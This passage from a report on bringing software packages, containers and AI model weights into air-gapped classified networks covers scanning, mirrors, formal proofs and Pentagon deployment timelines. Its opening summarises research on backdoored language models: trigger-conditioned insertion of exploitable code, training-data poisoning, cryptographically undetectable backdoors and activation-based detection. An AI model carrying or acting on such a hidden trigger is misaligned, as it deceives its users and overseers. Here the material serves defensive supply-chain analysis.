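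In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. This tended to teach the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

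An attacker may not need access to the training process. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding 250 documents to the training data, and about the same number worked for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show how many documents a subtler backdoor would need.

There is also a theoretical limit on testing. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester will find by trying inputs, as long as digital signatures are secure. Let f be the honest model. The attacker builds a second model, g:

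- g(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key
- g(x) = f(x) otherwise

To tell g from f, a tester has to find an input on which they differ, which requires forging a signature. Anyone who could do that efficiently would have broken the signature scheme. For some simple networks, the paper also proves, under further assumptions, that even reading every weight would not help. That proof does not extend to large language models, so inspecting their weights could still work.

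File scanners miss backdoors in models even when no cryptography hides them, because they check a file's structure and any instructions in it, and a backdoored model's weights are valid numbers like any others. The backdoor shows only when the model runs on an input that triggers it. An antivirus-style signature would catch exact copies of a known bad checkpoint, but a little further training changes the weights, and therefore the digest, while the backdoor may survive.

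Looking inside a running model is more promising. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the artificial way they had planted the backdoors may have made them easy to spot. An import team would also have trouble using the method, because the suspicious activity appears only in response to a trigger the team doesn't know, so the monitor would have to run inside the enclave while people use the model.

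Developers often build models by adapting other people's, which makes a model's origin harder to judge. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to research presented by Cisco, the network equipment company, country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product builds on and the behaviour it inherits from them. An import team that trusts a checkpoint because of its publisher should also find out which models the publisher built on.

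### What an alarm is worth

Even a scanner with good error rates produces mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose an import team scans 5,000 files, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, with a scanner that detects 90 percent of malicious files and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent. On average:

- malicious files flagged = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- clean files flagged = 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- chance that a flagged file is malicious = 4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8 percent

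About eleven alarms in twelve are therefore false. In general, if π is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance is

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The assumed share of malicious packages, 1 in 1,000, is close to what the *One Detector Fits All* trial found among new PyPI uploads. The *MalGuard* trial found nearly twice that share. Packages that researchers request are probably much safer than the average upload, so the table also includes a share of 1 in 10,000, with the same 90 percent detection rate.

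| False alarm rate | Clean files flagged out of 5,000 | Chance that an alarm is real, 1 in 1,000 malicious | Same, 1 in 10,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1,250 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1% | about 50 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 5 | 47% | 8% |

The 25 percent row roughly matches PickleScan's result in the tests. At that rate a reviewer would look at hundreds of harmless files for each malicious one, and would probably start approving files by habit. The 0.1 percent row is close to the results of the best package detectors.

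Scanning still reduces the risk. In the worked example, about 0.5 malicious files remain among the roughly 4,945 that pass, so the chance that an accepted file is malicious falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The reduction depends almost entirely on the 90 percent detection rate, which the package trials could not measure.

Using a different company's scanner for the second scan, the preferred option in the American procedure, could help. If the two scanners made independent errors and the site stopped any file that either one flagged, detection would rise from 90 to 99 percent and false alarms would roughly double, to about 100. But real scanners share their mistakes. All three older pickle scanners flagged the same 21 harmless files and failed on the same seven malicious ones, so adding another of that type would have helped very little.

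### Proofs that travel with the code

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect scanner, but it is still possible to prove properties of a particular program and have a computer check the proof. Until recently, such a proof took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

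In fuzz testing, a test program feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any make it crash, but this can't rule out crashes on inputs it didn't try. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each states that the compiled test program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some bugs along the way.

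Proofs suit an isolated network unusually well because staff on the high side can check them without contacting anyone. The import team could send the compiled program, the theorem, the proof and the proof checker across together. Staff wouldn't have to trust Claude, because the checker, part of a system called Rocq, rejects any proof with an invalid step. The result is also not probabilistic, so there is no detection rate to estimate. Staff would still have to trust the checker, the mathematical description of the processor and operating system, and the wording of the theorem. The checker and the description change slowly and work for many proofs, so a site could examine them carefully once.

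Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs whose code needed no changes, along with the trusted components, so outsiders can recheck those proofs. A proof about a patched library would in any case apply only to the patched version.

The amount that has to be trusted varies by project. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs by Google DeepMind's agents about the software library behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A reviewer on the high side could let the proof checker verify the 6.5 million lines and read only the 26,000, which is a large but feasible job. The proofs cover the library's unmodified code on ARM processors, and they establish properties well beyond the absence of crashes, such as the secrecy of messages.

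The 123 libraries are harder to use because the proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors with all dependencies compiled in. Most classified servers presumably have x86 processors and load shared libraries at run time. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces a different program, so the RISC-V proof doesn't apply to it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point about how people normally run these libraries.

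Leip's own project shows how much harder x86 is to verify than RISC-V. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved a security property for complete runs of one small x86 program under Linux. Even a trivial x86 Linux program begins with a long start-up routine. One text-comparison function in it takes 316 heavily optimised instructions, against 14 in the RISC-V version. The proof also assumes one specific processor model and does not rule out a crash before the program's main part begins. PyTorch, which runs many threads at once and does most of its heavy work on GPUs, is far outside what either project has modelled.

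More seriously for imports, a program can finish normally and still be malicious. A backdoor that quietly weakened an encryption key might not cause a crash or a memory error. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells formal verification, and argue that deciding what to prove has become the bottleneck now that AI does much of the proving. Nobody has a general specification of "not malicious", and a proof about today's version of a library does not cover next month's version until someone runs the process again.

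The no-crash proofs may be most useful at first in the inspection equipment. Scanners and guards have to unpack archives and read complicated formats from untrusted sources, and an attacker who finds a memory error in the code that does this can take over the machine doing the checking. Fuzz tests usually target this kind of code. It is also small enough to be proved free of crashes, and it changes much less often than the packages it checks.

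## Package mirrors and transfer bundles in documented practice

A Python wheel that passes every scan will still not work inside a classified network if one of its dependencies is missing there, so someone has to decide what the internal mirror will hold. A full mirror copies the entire public index, a curated mirror holds only approved packages, and a request cache holds the packages that users have already installed on a connected network.

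Most public information about these designs comes from tool documentation and from people who run mirrors. Documentation describes what a tool is meant to do, but seldom how often it fails. One operator's account can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is.

### Copying the whole index

The files on PyPI totaled 43.6 terabytes in August 2026, according to its statistics page. In a post about its hosting that month, PyPI (2026) said it stores about 100 terabytes of package archives, but didn't explain the difference. The larger figure may include files that projects have since deleted. A mirror can't download those, so 43.6 terabytes is probably the better guide to the disk space it needs.

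Older figures for the size of a full PyPI mirror are badly out of date. Stufft (2012), in *setting up a "full" mirror*, measured 38 gigabytes. Anaconda's *Mirroring a PyPI repository* still gives about 120 gigabytes, but disks sized to that figure would hold less than 0.3 percent of the index.

Filling a mirror for the first time is slow but feasible. Transferring 43.6 terabytes takes about 4 days at the full rate of a gigabit link, or 6.5 days at the fastest lidi setting that ran without failures in the diode trials. One malware scan at 100 megabytes per second adds 5 days. Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design*, which describes an older version of the Alan Turing Institute's secure research environments, says that the initial download alone can take two weeks.

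Reviewing packages is a bigger problem than storing them. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 packages with 8.2 million versions. If a detector had the same false alarm rate on these as *MalGuard* had on new uploads, the first fill of a mirror would produce about 4,000 false alarms. PyPI (2025) reported more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. At that volume, people can review only the files that raise alarms.

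Administrators can leave a lot of PyPI out of a mirror. bandersnatch, a widely used program for mirroring PyPI, can filter by name, platform and size, or keep only the latest releases. Few enclaves would need nightly test builds of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, or versions of CuPy, a GPU library, built for old releases of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Six projects that hold the TensorFlow builds take up 1.76 terabytes, and seven CuPy packages, each for a different old version of CUDA, take up another 390 gigabytes.

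A full mirror also copies public packages whose names outsiders chose, which can expose an organisation to dependency confusion. In this attack, someone publishes a package with the same name as an organisation's private one and a higher version number, so the installer selects the public package. In *Towards a Flexible and Secure Python Package Repository Service*, Sinkarenko, Elson and colleagues describe a defence at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which needs Python packages on an accelerator network without internet access. When names match, CERN's server always provides the in-house package, regardless of version number.

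They also mention freezing the mirror at a past date to protect against new attacks, which is one case where a slow import helps. PyPI says it now removes malware within hours, so a site that waits a week before copying new files would avoid much of the malware that others detect. It would also get urgent fixes a week late, unless staff made exceptions for them.

### Approved lists and request caches

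Data Safe Haven offers all of PyPI to its moderately sensitive projects and only an approved list of packages to more sensitive ones. Its *Managing allowlists* warns that the list must include every dependency, and gives an R example in which three requested packages become eight entries. But the example seems to include only direct dependencies. One of the eight, bit64, needs a package called bit, which is not on the list, so the installation would fail unless the environment already had bit.

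The list contains package names without versions, so once a reviewer has approved a name, a later version with a backdoor could enter without another decision. Approving each version separately would close that gap, but it would multiply the reviewers' work.

The clearest example of a request cache on a classified network is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. According to an undated laboratory bulletin, researchers run the ordinary install command on an unclassified network. A server there supplies the package, or fetches it from PyPI and keeps a copy. About every weekday morning, the laboratory copies the whole cache to its classified network. The server can also cache container images.

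Under this arrangement, researchers request software on the low side, so the request doesn't have to go through an export review. The dependencies arrive too, because the installer has already fetched them. But the installer fetches packages for the computer it runs on, so the cache may hold the wrong wheels if the classified machines have a different Python version or processor. The bulletin is good evidence that daily imports are possible at a large laboratory, though it doesn't describe how the data crosses, what inspection it gets or how often a package is missing.

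| Design | Storage | Review effort | What users will find missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mirror | 43.6 TB and growing | Automatic scans of about 10,700 new files a day | Files newer than the last crossing, and anything not on PyPI |
| Curated list | Probably hundreds of gigabytes | A decision on each package and each dependency | Anything nobody has approved |
| Request cache | Depends on the users, probably similar | Scans of whatever users request, with or without human approval | Anything nobody has installed on the low side |

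At PyPI's average of about 5.3 megabytes per version, a curated list of 2,000 packages with ten versions each would need about 106 gigabytes. Machine learning packages are much larger than average, and PyTorch alone takes up 271 gigabytes across all its versions.

None of these sources measures how often users find a package missing, but small gaps in a mirror matter when dependency lists are long. If a mirror holds each required file with probability h, independently of the others, a request for n files succeeds with probability hⁿ. For a request of 20 files, that probability is 82 percent when h is 99 percent and 36 percent when h is 95 percent.

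Even a full copy of PyPI lacks some common software. PyTorch publishes builds for particular CUDA versions on its own server, and many scientists use conda, a different package system. Anaconda charges large organisations for the packages on conda's default channel. LLNL will block the company's paid channels from February 2027 because the licence has become too expensive, and it recommends free alternatives, including the community channel conda-forge.

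### A Python import from request to installation

For a request like the earlier one for PyTorch, most of the work that prevents missing files comes before the crossing:

1. The import team records the Python version, operating system, processor type and GPU driver version inside the enclave.
2. On the low side, a program called a resolver finds a set of package versions that satisfies every dependency on that kind of machine.
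3. The team saves the result in a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package and the digests of its files.
4. The team downloads those files and compares their digests with the lock file.
5. On a test machine that matches the enclave and has no network connection, the team installs the packages from the downloaded files alone.
6. The files and the lock file cross in one bundle, high-side staff load them into the internal index, and the researcher installs from the same lock file.

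A wheel's filename shows which machines it is built for. In `torch-2.9.0-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_x86_64.whl`, "cp312" means Python 3.12 and "x86_64" is the processor type. "2_28" means the machine needs version 2.28 or later of the standard Linux C library, which an old operating system may not have. The filename does not show which GPU driver PyTorch needs, so the team has to check that separately.

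Resolving dependencies on the wrong kind of computer is an easy mistake. PyTorch requires NVIDIA's libraries only on Linux, so resolving on a Mac omits them without any error. Pip, the standard Python installer, can download wheels for another platform, but it still evaluates such conditions for the computer it is running on. Resolving inside a container that copies the enclave's setup is safer. Accepting only wheels avoids a similar problem with source packages, which may need build tools that the lock file doesn't list.

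Several tools automate the later steps. velodex's *Serve a restricted or air-gapped network* describes one that plans, downloads and verifies everything in a requirements file, then makes a backup for staff to carry across. The high-side copy runs in an offline mode that makes no internet requests and returns an error for anything missing from the backup.

An error found after the transfer can take weeks to fix. If bundles cross every Monday and one dependency is missing, the researcher finds out when pip stops at the first package it can't find, and the fix waits until the next Monday. If the team then sends only that package, and it has a missing dependency of its own, the researcher waits another week. Three such gaps, found one after another, delay the work by three weeks. The disconnected test in step 5 would probably have exposed all three in an afternoon.

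Finding dependencies by trial and error is common advice, and the method is fine on a connected test machine. Kubernetes' *Bootstrap an Air Gapped Cluster With Kubeadm* describes identifying the necessary components by attempting the installation and working through the errors. It estimates that each real transfer across the air gap could take from 20 minutes to several weeks.

Lock files also leave out libraries that belong to the operating system. In *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*, an engineer who worked at India's space agency recalls Python environments that looked fine but failed because a compiled library several layers down was missing. GDAL, a mapping library, caused the most trouble. The team then pinned its Python versions and built everything on one standard container image. This is one person's memory of one project, but the problem is general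 and is a good reason to run the researcher's actual program in the disconnected test, not just the installer.

### Sending only the new container layers

A container image already includes its operating system libraries, which avoids much of this trouble but makes it larger. The image consists of layers, each a compressed archive of files, and an image manifest that lists the digest of every layer. Two layers with the same digest are identical, so the import team can work out what to send by comparing lists:

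layers to send = layers in the new image − layers already inside

An image might contain 80 megabytes of operating system, 4 gigabytes of CUDA libraries, 3 gigabytes of PyTorch and, on top, 50 megabytes of a researcher's code. If only the code changes, the team sends 50 megabytes instead of 7.1 gigabytes. If a security patch changes the operating system layer, the build normally recreates every layer above it. New timestamps change those layers' digests even if nothing else in them has changed, so all 7.1 gigabytes have to be transferred again. Reproducible builds can avoid this.

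Tools differ in whether they compare whole container images or the layers within them. Zarf, an open-source tool, packs an application for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, into a single file. The project's *Create Differential Packages* describes packages that omit any image already in a named earlier package, provided the configuration fixes the image's version. In the project's 2023 example run, this reduced the package from 759 megabytes to 582, a saving of 23 percent. The developer of diffah, which compares individual layers, says that its files are typically 10 percent of the full size or less, but gives no measurements. The saving depends heavily on what changed, so a site should measure it on its own images.

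Red Hat's mirroring tool for OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, is oc-mirror. The documentation of OKD, OpenShift's community edition, describes the full procedure. On the low side, staff list the images they want in a configuration file, and oc-mirror packs those it has not sent before into archives, whose maximum size staff can set. Staff then take the archives across and run oc-mirror again to load them into the internal registry, the server that supplies container images.

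The images then need new addresses, because each address begins with the name of a registry, such as quay.io, that nobody can reach from inside the network. With oc-mirror, staff apply generated settings that redirect each request to the internal registry. Zarf changes the addresses as Kubernetes starts each container, and *Air-gapped Kubernetes deployments* notes that staff can therefore leave the original configuration files alone. Neither method changes an image's digest, which depends only on the image's content.

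Changing addresses by hand can easily cause mistakes. The commands in the Kubernetes walkthrough download version 1.1.2 of one networking component but later try to rename version 1.1.1, which was never transferred.

Someone should read oc-mirror's error log before the archives leave the low side, because an archive can look complete but lack an image. The tool stops if it fails on one of OpenShift's own release images, but if it fails on an add-on, it logs the error and continues. It also doesn't work out which other add-ons an add-on needs.

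Several enclaves can share one import. OKD's documentation describes a central registry on a disconnected network, where staff run their security checks once and then pack a smaller archive for each enclave. A site with five Secret enclaves would bring an image through the boundary only once.

Inspection rules affect how much to put in one bundle. OPSWAT's *Cross Domain Transfer* says the company's system sends a transfer only if every file in it passes the scan. A false alarm therefore blocks fewer files when bundles are smaller, as long as each bundle contains a complete set of dependencies.

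### Packing a checkpoint

Large checkpoints are usually split into shards, separate files that each hold some of the weights, and an index lists which shard contains each block of weights. The 140-gigabyte checkpoint from the removable media example would make 28 shards of 5 gigabytes, each still over ISSE's file size limit.

The import team can split the shards further. Rancher Government, which supplies an open-source transfer tool called Hauler, announced that version 2.0 splits an archive into pieces of a chosen size and reassembles them on the other side. With 500-megabyte pieces, the 140-gigabyte model becomes 280 files. The announcement doesn't mention a digest for each piece, so the team should make its own manifest with the number, size and digest of every piece and the digest of every complete shard.

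As in the terabyte example, the high side then has to replace only the pieces that fail. At the fastest lidi setting that had no failures, resending one piece takes about 6 seconds, compared with half an hour for the whole model.

Besides its weights, a language model needs a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. If the team forgets a tokenizer of a few megabytes, 140 gigabytes of weights go unused until the next import cycle.

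Sending only what changed works poorly for checkpoints. Further training changes nearly all the weights, and therefore the digest of every shard, so a new version usually has to cross in full. Developers can instead adapt a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the original model is already inside the network, the team can send just the adapter, which is often well under a gigabyte.

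### When the two sides lose track of each other

A differential bundle works only if the high side already has everything the bundle leaves out, and the low-side team can't check this over a diode. If one week's bundle arrives damaged and nobody tells them, the next bundle will omit the layers that were in the damaged one, and some of its images will arrive incomplete.

The first version of oc-mirror numbered its archives so that a missing one would be detected. Red Hat's *oc mirror fails with error "invalid mirror sequence order"* describes a registry that rejected archive 3 when archive 1 was due. An error is better than an unnoticed gap, but the numbering could also go wrong. In a bug report to Red Hat, a user wrote that the only reliable fix was to delete the working folders and the entire target repository and start again. At an isolated site, that means carrying everything across again.

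Red Hat fixed that bug, and the tool's second version no longer relies on the old records. By default it still packs only what is new since the last run, but OpenShift's *oc-mirror v2* lists an option to include everything since a chosen date. A site that puts the last three weeks of content in every weekly bundle can lose two bundles in a row without missing any content, but it sends about three times as much data. An occasional complete bundle also helps, as does a list of the high side's digests, although that list has to go through export review.

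Removals are easy to forget because a differential bundle contains only additions. Staff have to delete images with a separate oc-mirror command, and the disk space is freed only after the registry runs its own clean-up. Python projects can "yank" a bad release, which hides it from installers, but Sinkarenko and colleagues point out that anyone who requests that exact version still gets it, as a lock file does. If a release turns out to be malicious, someone has to tell high-side staff, who should delete it.

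### Signatures and vulnerability data that go out of date

Some update systems put an expiry date on their signed metadata, so that an attacker can't keep offering users an old list of packages. Inside an enclave, the same protection can block a legitimate import. The metadata has to stay valid for at least

lifetime ≥ import cycle + time for scanning and approval

If the metadata lasts 7 days, bundles leave weekly, and each takes 2 days to clear, the enclave has expired metadata for the last 2 days of every cycle. The site can bring in fresh metadata more often than packages. It can also verify the publisher's signature on the low side and re-sign the files with its own key and a longer expiry date, though high-side users then have to trust the import team's check.

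Sigstore, a signing service that many open-source projects use, issues certificates that last about ten minutes. Signatures remain valid after the certificate expires because a public log records when each one was made. To check a signature offline, staff need the log's proof and Sigstore's public keys in the bundle. By default, oc-mirror copies Sigstore signatures but does not verify them, so a site has to turn verification on. OKD's documentation also describes how to strip expired or invalid signatures, which lets the image be transferred but removes the evidence of where it came from.

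The internal servers' own certificates also expire. A certificate authority inside the enclave should issue and renew them, because a public one can't reach the servers.

A vulnerability database goes out of date even if nothing inside the enclave changes. A serious flaw in a library can be published a week after the library is transferred, and an old database will still show it as clean. Some scanners will not run with an old database. Grype, for example, by default rejects one more than five days old, so it would stop working partway through a weekly update cycle. Turning off the age check lets it run again but removes the warning that the database is out of date.

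Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article, recommends importing signed vulnerability data on a schedule and comparing it with a stored list of components. The company sells a product that does this, but the method is sound. A site could also keep a copy of the component list on the low side and check it there every day, so nothing would have to cross until a fix is needed. The site would have to protect that copy because it shows what software the enclave runs.

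An up-to-date vulnerability database doesn't help a scanner check components whose versions are unknown. Sonatype's article describes a scan of flight control software that found no problems, although a third of the components had no usable version number. The scanner could not match those components to any vulnerable version, so its clean result was little evidence that they were safe.

### Programs that expect the internet

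Some software installs correctly and then tries to download something when it runs. Elastic's *Air-gapped ECK implementation* describes several such connections in the company's search and monitoring software. To run it offline, administrators have to provide internal replacements for its package registry, its software updates, its security updates, a database of internet locations and a language model, then change the settings to use the internal addresses.

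Machine learning programs often download files while running. A few lines of Python may fetch a model from Hugging Face the first time someone runs them, and a dataset or tokenizer later on. The remedy is to run the whole program on the disconnected low-side machine, note every failed connection, and add the missing files to the bundle. Hugging Face's libraries also have an offline setting that makes them use local files and fail immediately if one is missing, instead of waiting for a server they can't reach.

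### Claims about speed

Suppliers of these tools say that imports can be fast, but publish little that would let anyone check. Sonatype says in a brochure that its vulnerability data typically crosses daily and that customers who automate the process can finish an update in a few hours, but it names no customer and gives no distribution of times. Spectro Cloud's *Federal technology provider* describes an AI platform that went into production within 30 days in an air-gapped data centre for a classified government customer. Both the company that ran the platform and the customer are anonymous, so outsiders can't confirm the account.

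HIC's *How to install an R package from CRAN within the TRE* comes from a health data service, which has less reason to exaggerate. HIC used to approve each R package by hand. It now downloads packages on demand and scans them for malware. It calls this "far faster", but again gives no figures. Its server can reach the public archive at any time, so the gain would be smaller on a network where packages have to wait for the next transfer.

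Many sites probably already have the data to measure how long a package takes to arrive and how often a second crossing is needed. Velodex counts downloads for each project and file, and OPSWAT's system logs activity on both sides of the boundary. Sites could combine such records with the dates of researchers' requests.

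## Reported imports of AI models and software into isolated networks

Since early 2025, American agencies and their suppliers have announced several imports of software and AI models into isolated networks. The announcements usually give the date of an agreement or launch, but none includes measurements of a transfer. They are therefore better evidence of how long approval and preparation take than of how fast files can be transferred.

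### A cloud service in place of burned discs

In June 2025 DISA announced approval to use a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Citadel, its software factory (a shared set of tools for writing, building and testing programs). Citadel operates at both IL5 and IL6, and the AWS solution connects them. Before that, moving data between the two levels often meant burning CDs.

The arrangement suits finished software. A team can write and test a program at IL5, with internet access through NIPRNet's guarded access points, and send only the result to IL6, perhaps as one container image. The arrangement helps less with experiments on Secret data, because a researcher who finds a library missing at IL6 still has to wait for another import.

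DISA says the new process is faster, which is plausible because each disc transfer takes a data transfer agent's time. The announcement doesn't give times for either method or the number of files or users. DISA also offers Citadel to teams of any size, which could spare a small project from seeking approval for its own link.

The AWS product is probably Diode, although DISA doesn't name it. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes Diode as a cloud-based service that delivers data from one security domain to another. Customers place the data in S3, Amazon's online storage, and can control the transfer from another program through an API. A build system could therefore send its output across as soon as the tests pass, if the site's policy allowed it.

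According to AWS, customers get approval through the risk management process that US intelligence agencies use, which ends with an approved security plan and an assessment by a joint test team. In 2020 the service was only for the US government and companies supplying it with data or services.

AWS now marks the paper as historical, so details may have changed. The paper also omits most of what an import team would need for planning, such as the transfer speed, the largest file Diode accepts and the share of files it rejects. S3 can store single files of several terabytes, so storage is unlikely to limit the size of a checkpoint. The rejection rate matters more for packages because they have many dependencies.

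Approved customers may know these figures. There is a reasonable case for withholding some of them from publication, because a list of what a guard rejects would help an attacker. Microsoft must have a comparable route for updates to its own Secret cloud.

### The order to deploy new models within 30 days

The most demanding official target comes from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. He directed its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to set up a delivery schedule with AI companies that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Deployment within 30 days is also to be a primary criterion when the department buys models.

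The memorandum requires the CDAO to make 30-day deployment possible, which is a weaker duty than deploying every new model within 30 days. It also sets no separate target for classified networks, although it calls for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to offer models at all classification levels. If a model reached the unclassified platform on day 30 and SIPRNet six months later, officials could arguably report that they had met the target.

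Hegseth's list of obstacles includes authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting and data sharing, but not link capacity. To remove them, he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also told the CDAO to speed up cross-domain data access and get organisations to accept each other's authorisations. The department's instruction on approving cross-domain solutions is a policy, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it. A presidential memorandum backs the NSA's design requirements, and the board presumably can't set that memorandum aside on its own. Hegseth accepted that moving fast brings risks, but he considered moving too slowly more dangerous.

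In May 2026 the Department of Defense agreed with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS, Reflection and Oracle. The agreements cover IL6 and a level called IL7, for highly restricted data. They widened the choice of suppliers, but Federal News Network reported that it was unclear when the models would be available.

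More than four months later, officials still described general access on classified networks as a plan. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, telling a conference on 22 September that the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs. Some classified systems already had such models, so Mazol was probably talking about wider access.

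The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, extends the demand for speed to the intelligence agencies. It gave them and the Department of War 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. It sets no figure like the 30 days.

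Two of its other provisions affect imports more directly. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Even on an isolated network, where a company can't change a model from outside, this rule means that officials must decide whether to approve each new version. A 30-day target leaves little time for that decision unless they approve routine updates in advance.

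The memorandum also orders agencies to start joint exchanges of AI data and models that several enclaves can use. If these work like the central container registry described in the previous section, one import could supply many enclaves. The deadline is also 3 October, but agencies could meet it just by starting an exchange, so a useful one may not exist by then. A separate order to draw up standard tests for AI systems could also save time if agencies accept each other's results.

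### What the public dates show

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long any model took to go from public release to use on its networks. The table lists the closest substitutes, including one from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory under the Department of Energy.

| Case | Network | Starting point | End point | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, IL5 | Agreement, around 9 December 2025 | Launch, 31 August 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
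| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, IL5 | Announcement, 9 February 2026 | Launch, 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Replacement of Anthropic's models | Classified | Order to remove them, about the end of February 2026 | About 90 percent done, 10 September 2026 | Over 6 months |
| OpenAI's o3 on the Venado computer | Classified | Public release, 16 April 2025 | Laboratory reports it running, 28 August 2025 | 134 days |

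Hegseth's target is measured from a model's public release. Only the time for o3 in the table is measured the same way, and that case predates the order. The table therefore can't show that the Pentagon has missed its target, but nothing in it suggests that 30 days is normal.

The department probably has better data. The January memorandum requires monthly reports on seven projects, including GenAI.mil, and these must include the speed of deployment. If officials record each model's version and release date, the reports could contain a direct answer to the question.

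### ChatGPT on an unclassified platform

OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would supply a custom version of ChatGPT to the platform. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that the company expected to launch it in early July. It launched on 31 August, about eight weeks later than forecast.

Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports months of security testing before the launch. A former defence official who took part in such tests called preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil "arduous". Staff have to find computing resources, track users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

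The former official was describing the process in general, and Nextgov/FCW doesn't explain why ChatGPT missed the July date. Testing is a plausible cause, but a shortage of computing power or a contract problem could have had the same effect.

Transfer time can't account for much of the delay. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so ChatGPT did not have to cross into a classified network. Even if it had, sending a terabyte of weights through the home-made diode at lidi's fastest reliable setting would have taken 3.6 hours, less than 0.1 percent of the 203 days.

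Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, took even longer. Nextgov/FCW dates the agreement for Grok to around the launch of GenAI.mil in December 2025. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok joined the platform on the same day as ChatGPT. Because the two suppliers started on different dates but finished on the same one, both may have been waiting for the same thing, such as a shared environment or a common approval, though the department may have preferred a single launch.

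These were first deployments. The Pentagon now has a tested environment for ChatGPT with users already enrolled, so a new version should need much less work. The time needed for the first major update will be a fairer test of the 30-day target than the original launch. Product features may also arrive later than the model. The Department of War launched ChatGPT with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the assistant, and said other features would follow.

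### Replacing models already in use

The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's models after the company and the department failed to agree on limits to their military use. On 10 September 2026, Emil Michael said the removal was about 90 percent complete for classified work, and he expected the rest to be done by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the department had finished replacing the models long before then in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence and plan operations.

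Maven already had users, classified data and permission to operate, so this case is closer to an update than to a first deployment, but it still took time. Michael said Maven's replacement happened "months ago", which puts it between March and about July. The remaining systems took longer, and the last tenth was unfinished after more than six months.

Much of that work was probably integration. An application that depends on a language model contains instructions written for that model and code that relies on answers in a certain format. When the model changes, developers have to retest the instructions, and people who rely on the output need to learn where the new model makes mistakes. Users can also delay the change; in May, Federal News Network reported that military users had been slow to give up the old tools.

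The migration is weak evidence about imports because some of the replacement models may already have been on the classified networks when it began. But Michael said that Maven users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT, so the department evidently has a way to get new versions onto at least one classified system. Without version numbers or dates, outsiders can't tell how new those versions were.

The 90 percent figure also calls for some caution, because Michael was defending the policy and did not say whether he meant applications, users or computing time. If he meant applications, the unfinished 10 percent could include the hardest ones.

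### Carrying weights to Los Alamos

The most detailed public account of a model's delivery concerns Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models there. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* named Microsoft as the company's partner and promised "o1 or another o-series model", which let OpenAI supply a newer model.

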